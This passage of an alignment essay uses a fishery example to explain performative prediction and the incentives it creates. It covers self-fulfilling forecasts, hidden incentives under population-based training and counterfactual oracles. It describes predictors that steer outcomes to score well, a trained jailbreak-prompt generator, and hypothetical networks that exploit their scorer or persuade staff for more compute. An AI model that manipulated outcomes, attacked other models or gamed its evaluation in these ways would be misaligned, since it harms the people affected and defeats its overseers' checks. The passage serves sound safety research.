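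Liu and colleagues estimate Z from the batch of answers the model has already written to each question. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL reached 40.9% accuracy and GRPO reached 32.5%. A language model rated the diversity of the solutions on a scale of 1 to 5, giving GFlowRL 3.9 and GRPO 1.2. With a 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL's advantage in accuracy was much smaller, 83.4% to 82.4%, although it had trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

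With β at its default of 8, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target distribution multiplies the relative weight of a correct chain by e^8, or about 3,000. These models therefore don't sample explanations in proportion to their probability of being true. The target comes close to maximizing reward in how it weights right answers against wrong ones, but it keeps the original model's proportions among the correct chains, so the model needn't settle on a single solution.

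GFlowRL also shows that you can't tell much about a system's purpose from its objective. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used it to train a model that writes prompts to get other language models to comply with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the first attack succeeded 82.5% of the time, averaged over three target models. The training algorithm was still matching a distribution to a reward, but the reward now measured an effect on another system.

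### Search as control of its own computation

Even an ordinary search includes some control. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski points out that a clever search has to choose which candidate to evaluate next. Each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. The search's task as a controller is to find the target quickly.

Suppose the program needs an hour of simulation to compute the likelihood of one combination of causes, and the agency has 100 hours. The program can evaluate fewer than a tenth of the 1,024 combinations. If warm water alone explains the survey well, the program might next try warm water with disease. If it spends all 100 hours on variations of overfishing, it may never evaluate the best hypothesis.

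Some algorithms build a model of which candidates are likely to score well. Demski notes that they usually avoid running a second search within that model, but that a second search can be worthwhile when evaluating a candidate takes enough resources. A program might then carefully plan which simulations would be most informative. It would be controlling its own computation in the full sense, with a model, a plan and limited resources, even though the agency still used it only to select a hypothesis.

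### Could inner control spread outwards?

The trajectory-balance loss does not reward a network for steering outside events, even if the network is trained to steer its own construction steps or computing time. The reward is computed from the prior and the likelihood of a survey that the agency has already carried out. If the network samples overfishing more often than the posterior warrants, and the regulator reacts by cutting the quota, the loss goes up because the network's probabilities are wrong. It stays up even if the fish recover.

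This argument is about what training rewards, and a real network may learn something different. No network reaches zero loss on 10^30 hypotheses, and a network's learned ranking criterion may depart from the posterior when a survey is unlike the simulated ones. Most such departures would be mistakes about fish. For one to amount to steering, the network would also have to represent how its output affects the sea and choose its output partly because of that effect. A policy and a value function don't give the network this ability, because the value of a partial hypothesis depends only on the hypotheses that the network could still build from it.

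A change in the reward could turn this into control. If the agency scored the network by whether the regulator liked the report, or by the size of next year's stock, the same algorithm would favour reports that had those effects. The network that attacks other language models learned from a reward of this kind. The 2026 proposal for a disinterested predictor is meant to keep such rewards out of training. Its first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the 2021 GFlowNet paper.

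A wider choice of actions could also matter. In drug discovery, evaluating a candidate may mean running a laboratory test, so choosing what to evaluate next already changes something outside the computer. A search program that only chooses the next simulation can't get more than its 100 hours of computing time. But if it could also send messages to the agency's staff, and training rewarded it for finding good hypotheses by any means, it might learn to persuade them to give it more.

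## What happens when a published prediction changes the outcome?

So far we have used the ranker to explain a past decline, which its reports can't change. But if the agency publishes an estimate of the chance that the stock will collapse next year, skippers and the regulator may react in ways that change that chance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

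A report about the past can also be performative if people check it against something it affects. Suppose the agency scores the ranker by comparing its report with the verdict of an official inquiry, and the inquiry's members read the report before they decide. The ranker can then change the verdict, even though it can't change the cause they are investigating.

### Can a public forecast come true?

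The problem is much older than machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the 2020 paper, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that made it wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast could still come true.

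Let q be the published chance of an event and f(q) the true chance once people have read q. The forecast is correct if f(q) = q, and such a q is called a fixed point. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because the graph of f runs unbroken from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge and so must touch the diagonal, where f(q) = q.

Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the regulator closes the fishery whenever the published chance of collapse is 0.5 or more, and the true chance is 0.7 if the fishery stays open and 0.3 if it closes. Any forecast of 0.5 or more closes the fishery and is therefore too high, while any lower forecast leaves it open and is too low.

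There may also be several fixed points. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how the researchers assume readers respond, a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be correct if published.

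### Why scoring rules normally reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. The negative logarithm used to train the ranker is strictly proper. So is squared error, (y − q)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

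Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.6 whatever the agency publishes. A forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 if the stock collapses and 0.36 if it survives, or 0.24 on average. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 both average 0.25, so the agency does best by publishing its honest estimate.

In general, if the true chance is c, the expected squared error is

(q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The first term is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest at a chance of 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster with no influence on c can reduce only the first term, by being accurate. A forecaster with influence can reduce either, and may do better overall by giving up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

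### Warnings that reduce fishing

Suppose a worrying forecast makes skippers fish less, so that publishing a forecast of q makes the chance of collapse 0.9 − 0.5q. The only fixed point is q = 0.6, where the forecast equals the resulting chance. But substituting 0.9 − 0.5q for the chance of collapse in the formula above gives an expected error of 2q² − 2.3q + 0.9, which is lowest at q = 0.575.

| Forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
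|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.02250 | 0.22750 | 0.25000 |
| 0.575 | 0.6125 | 0.00141 | 0.23734 | 0.23875 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24000 | 0.24000 |

The best-scoring forecast therefore understates the danger, even though the scoring rule is meant to reward honesty. This happens because any forecast other than 0.5 gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome. After publishing 0.6, the forecaster's penalty is 0.16 if the stock collapses and 0.36 if it survives, so a collapse improves the forecaster's score by 0.2. A slightly weaker warning leads to more fishing, which makes a collapse more likely.

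*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson worked on, compares this to a market. A trader who holds many tickets that each pay a dollar if some event happens wants it to happen. The trader may profit overall from buying one more ticket at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because it raises the value of the tickets they already hold.

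Perdomo and colleagues have names for both solutions. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when one counts its own effect on the data, so 0.575 is optimal. It is performatively stable if no other prediction would have done better on the data it produced. The stable forecast is 0.6, because the chance of collapse is then 0.6, and no other number fits that chance better. In symbols, with L(q, c) as the expected loss from forecasting q when the chance is c:

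- an optimal q minimizes L(q, f(q))
- a stable q* minimizes L(q, f(q*)) over all q

In the second line, the chance stays at f(q*) while q varies. With a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

At a forecast of 0.575, with the chance of collapse held at 0.6125, raising the forecast lowers the expected error at a rate of 0.075, because the forecast gets closer to the truth. But the stronger warning also makes a collapse less likely, which raises the expected error at the same rate. A forecaster who counts both effects therefore stops at 0.575, while one who counts only the first continues to 0.6. How engineers train a network on outcomes it has influenced can affect which behavior it learns.

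Repeated retraining leads to the stable forecast in this example. Suppose the agency could measure the chance of collapse each year and use it as the next forecast. Starting from 0.9, it would publish 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, and the distance from 0.6 would halve each year. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the loss function is suitably curved and predictions affect the data weakly enough.

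The word "stable" is slightly misleading, though. The bank forecast of 0.6 is performatively stable, but retraining from 0.59 or 0.61 would move the forecast away from 0.6, towards 0.1 or 0.9.

### Boats that race a closure

Now suppose a high forecast instead makes collapse more likely. If the published chance of collapse is 0.5 or more, skippers expect the regulator to close the fishery soon, so they rush to catch what they can first. The actual chance of collapse is then 0.95, compared with 0.2 when the forecast is below 0.5.

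Both 0.2 and 0.95 are fixed points. The expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 at the second. A forecaster who minimizes expected error publishes 0.95, the fleet panics, and the stock almost certainly collapses. Unlike the best-scoring forecast in the first example, which was slightly wrong, this one is exactly right, so nobody could detect the problem by checking its accuracy.

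The forecaster gains when the outcome is predictable, whether or not the stock collapses. If calm skippers left the stock with a 0.02 chance of collapse, the low forecast would have an expected error of 0.0196, and the same forecaster would publish 0.02.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the loss from a new prediction into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part is the loss on data produced under the current prediction, and the steering part is the change in loss that comes from changing the data. Suppose the agency publishes 0.2 and considers switching to 0.95. On the current data, 0.95 would have an expected error of 0.7225, compared with 0.16 for 0.2. But publishing 0.95 changes the sea, which lowers its error by 0.675, to 0.0475, so all of the improvement over 0.2 comes from steering.

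A forecaster who only fits the existing data would stay at 0.2, or at 0.95 if that had been the first forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even when a better prediction exists. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) connects stability to a demanding form of calibration. If a predictor's probabilities match the outcomes it brings about across a rich enough set of cases, it is also stable under standard losses such as squared error. The agency therefore can't use good calibration to determine which of the two seas it has ended up with.

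The incentive also differs in size between the examples. Publishing 0.575 instead of 0.6 lowers the forecaster's loss by only 0.00125 a year on average, and a forecaster learning by trial and error would need thousands of years of surveys to notice. Publishing 0.95 instead of 0.2 lowers it by 0.1125, which the forecaster could notice within a few decades.

### How far the best score can be from the truth

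Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could solve the problem. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f that has that probability as its only fixed point, but for which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when f changes by less than the forecast does. They also showed that, for a broad class of smooth random responses, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

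They then limited how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. For two outcomes, their bound is

inaccuracy ≤ influence × stake ÷ cost of misreporting

The influence is how fast the true chance changes with the forecast. The stake is how much the score depends on whether the event happens. The penalty for misreporting is how sharply the expected score curves downwards as the forecast moves away from the truth, and for squared error it is 2. In the warning example, the influence is 0.5 and the stake at 0.575 is 0.15, so the gap between the forecast of 0.575 and the true chance of 0.6125 is 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 2 = 0.0375.

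The gap can be much larger. Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.625 + 0.25q, so the influence is only half as strong as in the warning example and the fixed point is 0.83. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 1, even though the true chance is then 0.875. The logarithmic rule does better because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited. According to *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, forecasts under that rule can be off by up to about 5 percentage points at this level of influence.

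For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to make the inaccuracy as small as one likes, given a known limit on the forecast's influence. Their rule uses exponential functions to make the penalty for misreporting very large compared with the stake at every forecast. As a result, the penalty for an error can be vastly larger at one probability than at another. In their example, a human expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They also proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. A network trained with such a rule might become very good at some probabilities and poor at others.

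Even that solution does not work for three or more outcomes. If the agency forecasts collapse, decline and recovery, and knows only the maximum strength of its influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

These are worst cases, so Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear responses with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, equivalent to putting one outcome 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The fixed point's distance from equal probabilities had a larger but less reliable effect on the error than the strength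 of the influence did. They describe these as toy models, and a real fleet's response to a forecast is unlikely to be random or linear.

For a ranker that explains the past, the influence is zero, so the bound is zero and an ordinary proper rule still rewards honesty.

### Changing the question or the score

Another solution is to forecast what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies such forecasts. In the example with no fixed point, the agency could publish a 0.7 chance of collapse if the fishery stays open and a 0.3 chance if it closes. Both forecasts are correct whatever the regulator does. This works if the forecasts affect the stock only through her decision, so it fails if skippers read them and start racing to catch fish.

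A correct conditional forecast may not have the best score. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also applies to the herring. The stock has a 0.5 chance of recovering after a large cut in the quota and a 0.25 chance after a small one, and the regulator picks whichever cut has the higher forecast chance of recovery. With honest forecasts, she picks the large cut, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely claims that the large cut has only a 0.2 chance of working, she picks the small one, and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875 because the false forecast is never tested.

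Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general, and they offer two solutions. One is to score the forecaster mainly by the regulator's measure of success and add a smaller reward for accuracy. This gets the regulator the decision she would want by giving the forecaster a goal for the sea, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who wanted a forecaster without such a goal.

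The other removes the unpredictability term and penalizes the forecaster only for inaccuracy. This takes more than one outcome, because a single outcome doesn't reveal the true chance. Suppose two separate herring stocks get the same forecast and respond independently in the same way. The correction that Boeken and colleagues derive then amounts to multiplying the two errors, (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q), and the average of this product is exactly (q − c)². In the warning example, the average is zero only at 0.6. In the race, it is zero at both 0.2 and 0.95, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing a panic. To use this correction, the agency would need herring stocks in a second sea, or at least in enough similar bays.

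*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. Suppose two forecasters predict the effects of both cuts, and each gets a score equal to the other's error minus its own. If both are honest and equally well informed, both score zero whichever cut the regulator chooses. Pushing her towards the more predictable cut makes the task easier for both forecasters, so neither improves its score.

The agency cannot use any scoring rule to find out how the fleet will respond to a new forecast. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off in *Performative Learning Theory* between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. An agency that studied only the skippers who send in logbooks might then believe its forecasts were accurate when they were wrong for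 the rest of the fleet.

### Predictors that include themselves in the world

To predict how the fleet will respond, a predictor has to model people who may be modelling it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents in this position. These agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent models only its environment.

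This could lead to an endless regress, in which the agency predicts the skippers, who predict the agency, and so on. The theory avoids this regress if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe with the agent inside it, a condition called a grain of truth. Bayesian predictions then converge to the truth even though everyone is still learning. The condition is hard to meet because the agent has to represent a world that contains something as complex as itself. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for idealized agents by using a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that no one could run on a real computer.

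Including oneself in the model also changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a neighbouring country runs a copy of the agency's network for a sea that shares the same herring. The network's forecast is good evidence of what the copy will forecast, though it doesn't cause the copy's forecast. The agents in the theory use such evidence when they choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. These agents still cooperate when they play against an identical copy, because their own cooperation indicates that the copy will cooperate too. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, considers only what an action causes.

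A forecaster faces the same choice. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a causal reasoner that treats the link between its forecast and the event as a correlation it can't use. Such a forecaster can settle only on a fixed point, like 0.6 in the warning example. An evidential reasoner would take the link into account and publish 0.575. So two predictors with the same beliefs about the fleet and the same scoring rule could publish different numbers.

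Self-prediction doesn't by itself create a goal. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe both predict and plan for reward. A network that only predicts could predict that publishing a forecast of 0.95 would empty the sea, and still have no goal that favors publishing 0.95 over 0.2.

### Effect, preference and choice

A forecast has an effect if the true chance of the event depends on it, which only requires that readers react. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measure this effect as the largest average change a firm could cause in people's data by deploying any of its available predictors. This quantity, performative power, can be estimated without knowing the firm's goal. The paper also proves that it limits how much a firm can gain by steering people, so a forecaster whose readers don't react can do no better than fit the data. However, high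 performative power doesn't show that a firm is steering people.

A forecaster prefers an effect if it publishes a different number because of the effect that number will have. The agency can test for this by taking one point off the penalty whenever the herring survive. This bonus depends only on the outcome, so if forecasts had no effect, it wouldn't change the best forecast and the rule would still be strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* uses an equivalent rule to show that a strictly proper rule can favour either outcome.

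| | Lowest expected penalty | The same, with the bonus | Chance held fixed, with or without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings reduce fishing | 0.575 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Boats race a closure | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.95, depending on the start |

With the bonus, a forecaster who minimizes the expected penalty exaggerates the danger, publishing 0.7 when the true chance is 0.55, because the stronger warning protects the stock. In the race, the same forecaster switches from causing a collapse to preventing one. The forecaster in the last column ignores the bonus, though its forecasts affect the sea just as much. Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty excludes the first forecaster and allows the second, because it requires only that no utility over an answer's downstream effects influences the answer.

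In the race, even a forecaster with no such preference has to choose between 0.2 and 0.95, the only correct forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson show that if a forecaster holds the chance fixed, its starting point and how it adjusts determine which one it reaches. The two outcomes are very different for the fish, but the forecaster hasn't compared them. If it picks 0.95 because the error is lower there, it has compared them, and its choice is a preference. If the agency's own code picks 0.2 because the agency wants fish, the preference belongs to the agency.

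A ranker is therefore a control process in Demski's sense only if it has a preference. If its report affects the sea but it has no preference, it is at most part of someone else's control process, like the thermometer in a thermostat. With a preference, it uses its one real report to move the sea towards a state in which it scores well. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* reaches a similar conclusion about predictors that maximize such a score, saying that they "essentially act like agents". The preference can be for low error and doesn't have to concern the fish themselves.

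The search for a fixed point is a harder case. A predictor might test forecasts in its model of the fleet until it finds one that would come true, and then publish it. This is selection, and the predictor attaches no value to any state of the sea. Yet it uses its model of its own influence to choose what to publish, and if the only forecast that would come true is one that sends every boat out at once, the search will find it. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that such a search could have bad consequences, and they think the safest predictors would predict only things they can't influence.

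## Which feedback loops make training reward steering?

A forecaster that publishes 0.95 because a panic is easy to predict has a preference about what happens in the sea. Training can reward that preference only if the forecasts' effects feed back into whatever shapes the forecaster. The fish agency could run its system in five ways, which differ in what feeds back.

| What comes back | What gets selected | Who or what selects | Does training reward steering? |
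|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody reads the report | Hypotheses | The network | No |
| Nothing, but the regulator acts on the report | Hypotheses, then a quota | The network, then the regulator | No, though she steers |
| Later surveys, as ordinary training data | Weights that fit the records | The training algorithm | Not by itself |
| Scores on events that the forecasts influenced | Updates or whole versions | The training algorithm or the agency | It can |
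| Data from experiments the ranker chose | Experiments | The ranker | Depends on the reward |

### Loops that stop short of the score

In the first arrangement, the network learns from simulated surveys and nobody uses its list, so no real herring are involved.

In the second arrangement, the regulator reads the list and steers the fish stock by cutting the quota. Every training loss came from the simulator, so nothing that happened at sea has shaped the network's weights. A constant error in its rankings could still push the stock in one direction, but training didn't reward that push. This arrangement is hard to maintain, because if the staff check each year whether the network was right and replace it when it wasn't, its effects on the stock can influence which network they keep.

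In the third, the survey taken after the quota cut joins the training data for the next network. The main danger is that this network will underestimate the risk because its records leave out the regulator's decisions. If alarming surveys have always led to smaller quotas, it may learn that stocks tend to recover after alarming surveys, and report a low risk. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar error in a medical model that gave asthma patients a lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so a doctor who relied on the model to treat them less would harm them.

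Recorded effects matter more when another program optimizes against them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a plan to stop recommendation systems from manipulating their users. The plan rewards the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. But if engineers fit that model to past data, as they commonly do, it reflects how people change in response to what they see, and the recommender can still exploit that change. A program that chose fishery reports by their predicted results, using a model of the fleet fitted to earlier reports, could exploit the fleet's responses in the same way.

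### Two versions of one forecaster

In the example of the race to fish before a closure, a forecast of 0.5 or more raises the chance of collapse to 0.95, and a lower one leaves it at 0.2. Suppose two engineers train the same network from different starting weights, and each version keeps learning from the scores its forecasts receive in the waters where it publishes. Version A starts with low forecasts and settles on 0.2, while version B starts with high ones and settles on 0.95, and both are correct in their own waters.

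Suppose also that the herring live in twenty separate bays, and the agency tries each version in ten of them for a season. On average the stock collapses in two of A's bays and in nine or ten of B's. The expected squared error is 0.16 for A and 0.0475 for B, and B will have the lower average error in about 91% of such trials. So the agency keeps B and uses it everywhere. The next season it can expect the stock to collapse in 19 bays, compared with four if it had used A.

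Nobody intended this outcome. Each version only moved its forecast towards what it observed, and neither compared a calm sea with a panicked one. The agency compared the two versions' error figures, which was a sensible way to choose a forecast. But those figures depended on the state of the sea, so choosing between them also meant choosing which state the sea would be in. Selection among the predictors steered the outcome without either predictor needing a goal.

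The rule favours whatever is easy to predict, which is not necessarily a collapse. Choosing between two versions applies at most one bit of selection. A company that keeps the best of a thousand versions applies about ten bits, and it can then repeat the process starting from that version.

Here the agency could protect itself by counting collapses as well as errors, because an empty bay is easy to notice. If a news service's readers gradually became more predictable, the service would have nothing so obvious to count.

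### What an update gives credit for

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019), which he labels "very rough intuitions", explains why training updates usually don't reward steering, even though keeping the better version can.

Suppose a network could make next year's question much easier by publishing a slightly worse forecast this year. Supervised learning, in which the network learns from correct answers, handles one question at a time. This year's update weakens the weights that made the forecast worse. Next year's update strengthens the weights that took advantage of the easy question, which needn't be the ones that made it easy. Other parts of the network can benefit without having helped to make the question easier, and Demski compares them to parasites. Manipulation therefore tends to disappear, unless the same weights happen to both set it up and exploit it. Reinforcement learning differs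 because it explicitly tracks how actions help later scores.

But an agency loses this protection when it keeps a whole version. It keeps every weight in version B, both those that predict the panic and those that cause it. More generally, Demski expected a selection process that favours good results to favour them regardless of how a system got them, so he was puzzled that systems so often pursue a goal through some channels and ignore others, which he calls partial agency. His tentative answer was that learning needs repeated episodes with feedback on each, which favours short-sighted systems by default. One reader proposed evolutionary algorithms as an exception, since they select on results over long runs, but later withdrew the argument.

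In the race, the forecast changes the outcome in the same season, so an argument about later questions doesn't rule out steering. Whether training rewards steering there depends on how the update uses the outcome. A supervised update only moves the forecast towards the outcome, so A stays near 0.2. A reinforcement learner gets only a score. If it tries both forecasts in different seasons, 0.95 will score better and the learner will publish it more often, even if its designers made it ignore every later season. Demski accepted a similar point from a commenter and concluded that short-sightedness may be a weaker condition than changing beliefs to fit the world and never the world to fit beliefs.

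Demski also put the problem into a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in the same *Partial Agency* sequence. A company is building a machine to predict everything for everyone, and an intern worries that it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. He had in mind a machine trained basically by gradient descent, which only corrects past errors. A mathematician in the story points out that correcting errors may not lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the predictions can cycle. In the earlier example where no forecast could be correct, the agency would publish 0.7, then 0.3, then 0.7 again.

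The intern's worry becomes much more serious if the company also compares several such machines and keeps the most accurate.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when engineers add such a comparison. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause a shift is present if doing so would improve performance. Such an incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to cause the shift even with unlimited capacity and experience.

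The paper uses two very small environments called unit tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If the first number has a variance of 1, guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss in this round and takes 1 off the expected loss in the next.

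The second test is a prisoner's dilemma against the learner's own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the present reward, so it passes the test if it defects. A learner that cooperates is giving up present reward to get more later, which its designers meant to rule out.

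Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Learners in large populations often failed, although the loss and the rewards were unchanged. More frequent copying also led to more failures.

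A population of five shows how this can happen even if the outer loop uses rewards from only a single round. All five cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting and earns 0.5. The outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of the defector. In the next round, the first defector earns −0.5 because it defected in the previous round, and a round later its copy earns −0.5 for the same reason. The defectors then have the lowest rewards, and the outer loop begins to replace them with cooperators.

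Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is that the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards across rounds, and it also produced cooperation, but only when the period was longer than one round. The second is correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round as well, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards that it didn't cause. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to cooperate for this reason in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. This required a specially chosen starting point, without which the learner always defected.

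Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round, so a different learner benefits from its investment. With swapping, both tests gave nearly the same results as without an outer loop, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every round. None of the Q-learning runs failed with swapping.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. These shifts were built into the simulation, and the experiment tested whether the outer loop would increase them. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with population-based training, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted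 of a single type of user.

Among equally accurate learners, those in the outer loop caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it. A weak recommender apparently can't benefit from an audience it is changing.

Context swapping failed in the recommender. The copies of the audience became different from one another, so the best recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another, and rotation mostly made learning harder. Context swapping wouldn't help with the race either, because even if Version B moved to a new bay every season, its forecast would still set off the panic in each bay in time for B to get the credit.

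These learners were tiny even by 2020 standards. The second test's learner had a single adjustable parameter, and the recommender had one hidden layer. The experiments therefore show that an outer loop can expose an incentive, but not how often this happens in large systems. The attack model that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026, with an explicit incentive, is strong evidence that large models can learn to steer other systems from a score. It doesn't show whether they would find an incentive that their designers had overlooked, which is the case that worried Krueger and colleagues.

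### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

The agency could instead break the feedback loop by changing which answers are scored. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

A random draw before each question determines whether the oracle's answer will be erased. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. If F is the quantity in question and E is the erasure, a proper scoring rule leads the oracle to answer with the expected value of F given E. That value doesn't depend on the answer, because nobody acts on an erased answer.

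This also solves the problem of the two versions if the agency compares them only on erased forecasts. Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.2 when nobody sees a forecast. A's expected error is then 0.16 and B's is 0.7225, so the agency keeps A.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased, but not on those that were published. The only published prediction that would have come true for this company was 10.5, and training didn't reward the network for finding it.

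Such errors are welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose the stock has a 0.9 chance of collapse without a forecast, and skippers respond to warnings by fishing less, as in the earlier example. The oracle publishes 0.9, and the chance falls to 0.45. But the oracle's public record will look poor, and an agency that replaced it with a predictor whose published forecasts were more accurate would restore the feedback loop.

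The design has other costs:

- The oracle learns only from erasures. If the agency hides one forecast in twenty and makes one a year, it gets a score about once in twenty years, and in that year the regulator has no forecast.
- Somebody has to find out the answer even when nobody has read it. The oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment works only if doctors really test the treatment after an erasure.
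- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. The first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.
- The oracle mustn't be able to influence the automatic scorer. A commenter on *Partial Agency* imagined a network that had learned to value a low number in the memory location that stores its loss, and that might eventually send an answer designed to exploit a flaw in the scoring program. Another thought training was far more likely to produce simpler goals.

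Later work changed where the erasure happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. No arrow runs from the world where people read the answer to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* limits erasures to the world that the system uses for planning. The regulator would then always get a forecast, but the answers would depend on how well that planning world represented an unread report.

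None of these designs stops a forecast from having effects. If the herring already had a 0.6 chance of collapse, an oracle with no stake in the outcome would publish 0.6, the boats would race, and the chance would rise to 0.95. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers, wouldn't prevent this either, because one bit, "high" or "low", is enough to start the race. They advise against asking that kind of oracle questions where giving an answer can make it come true.

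### Testing for steering by changing the effects

Outsiders often can't see how an agency trains and chooses its forecasters. Kenton and colleagues offer a test based on behaviour. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually on the right. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

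The answer depends on whether one includes the process that made the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep turning it on in the cold. If the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat a trained policy the same way. Once engineers freeze it, it generally can't adapt, although the training process could have.

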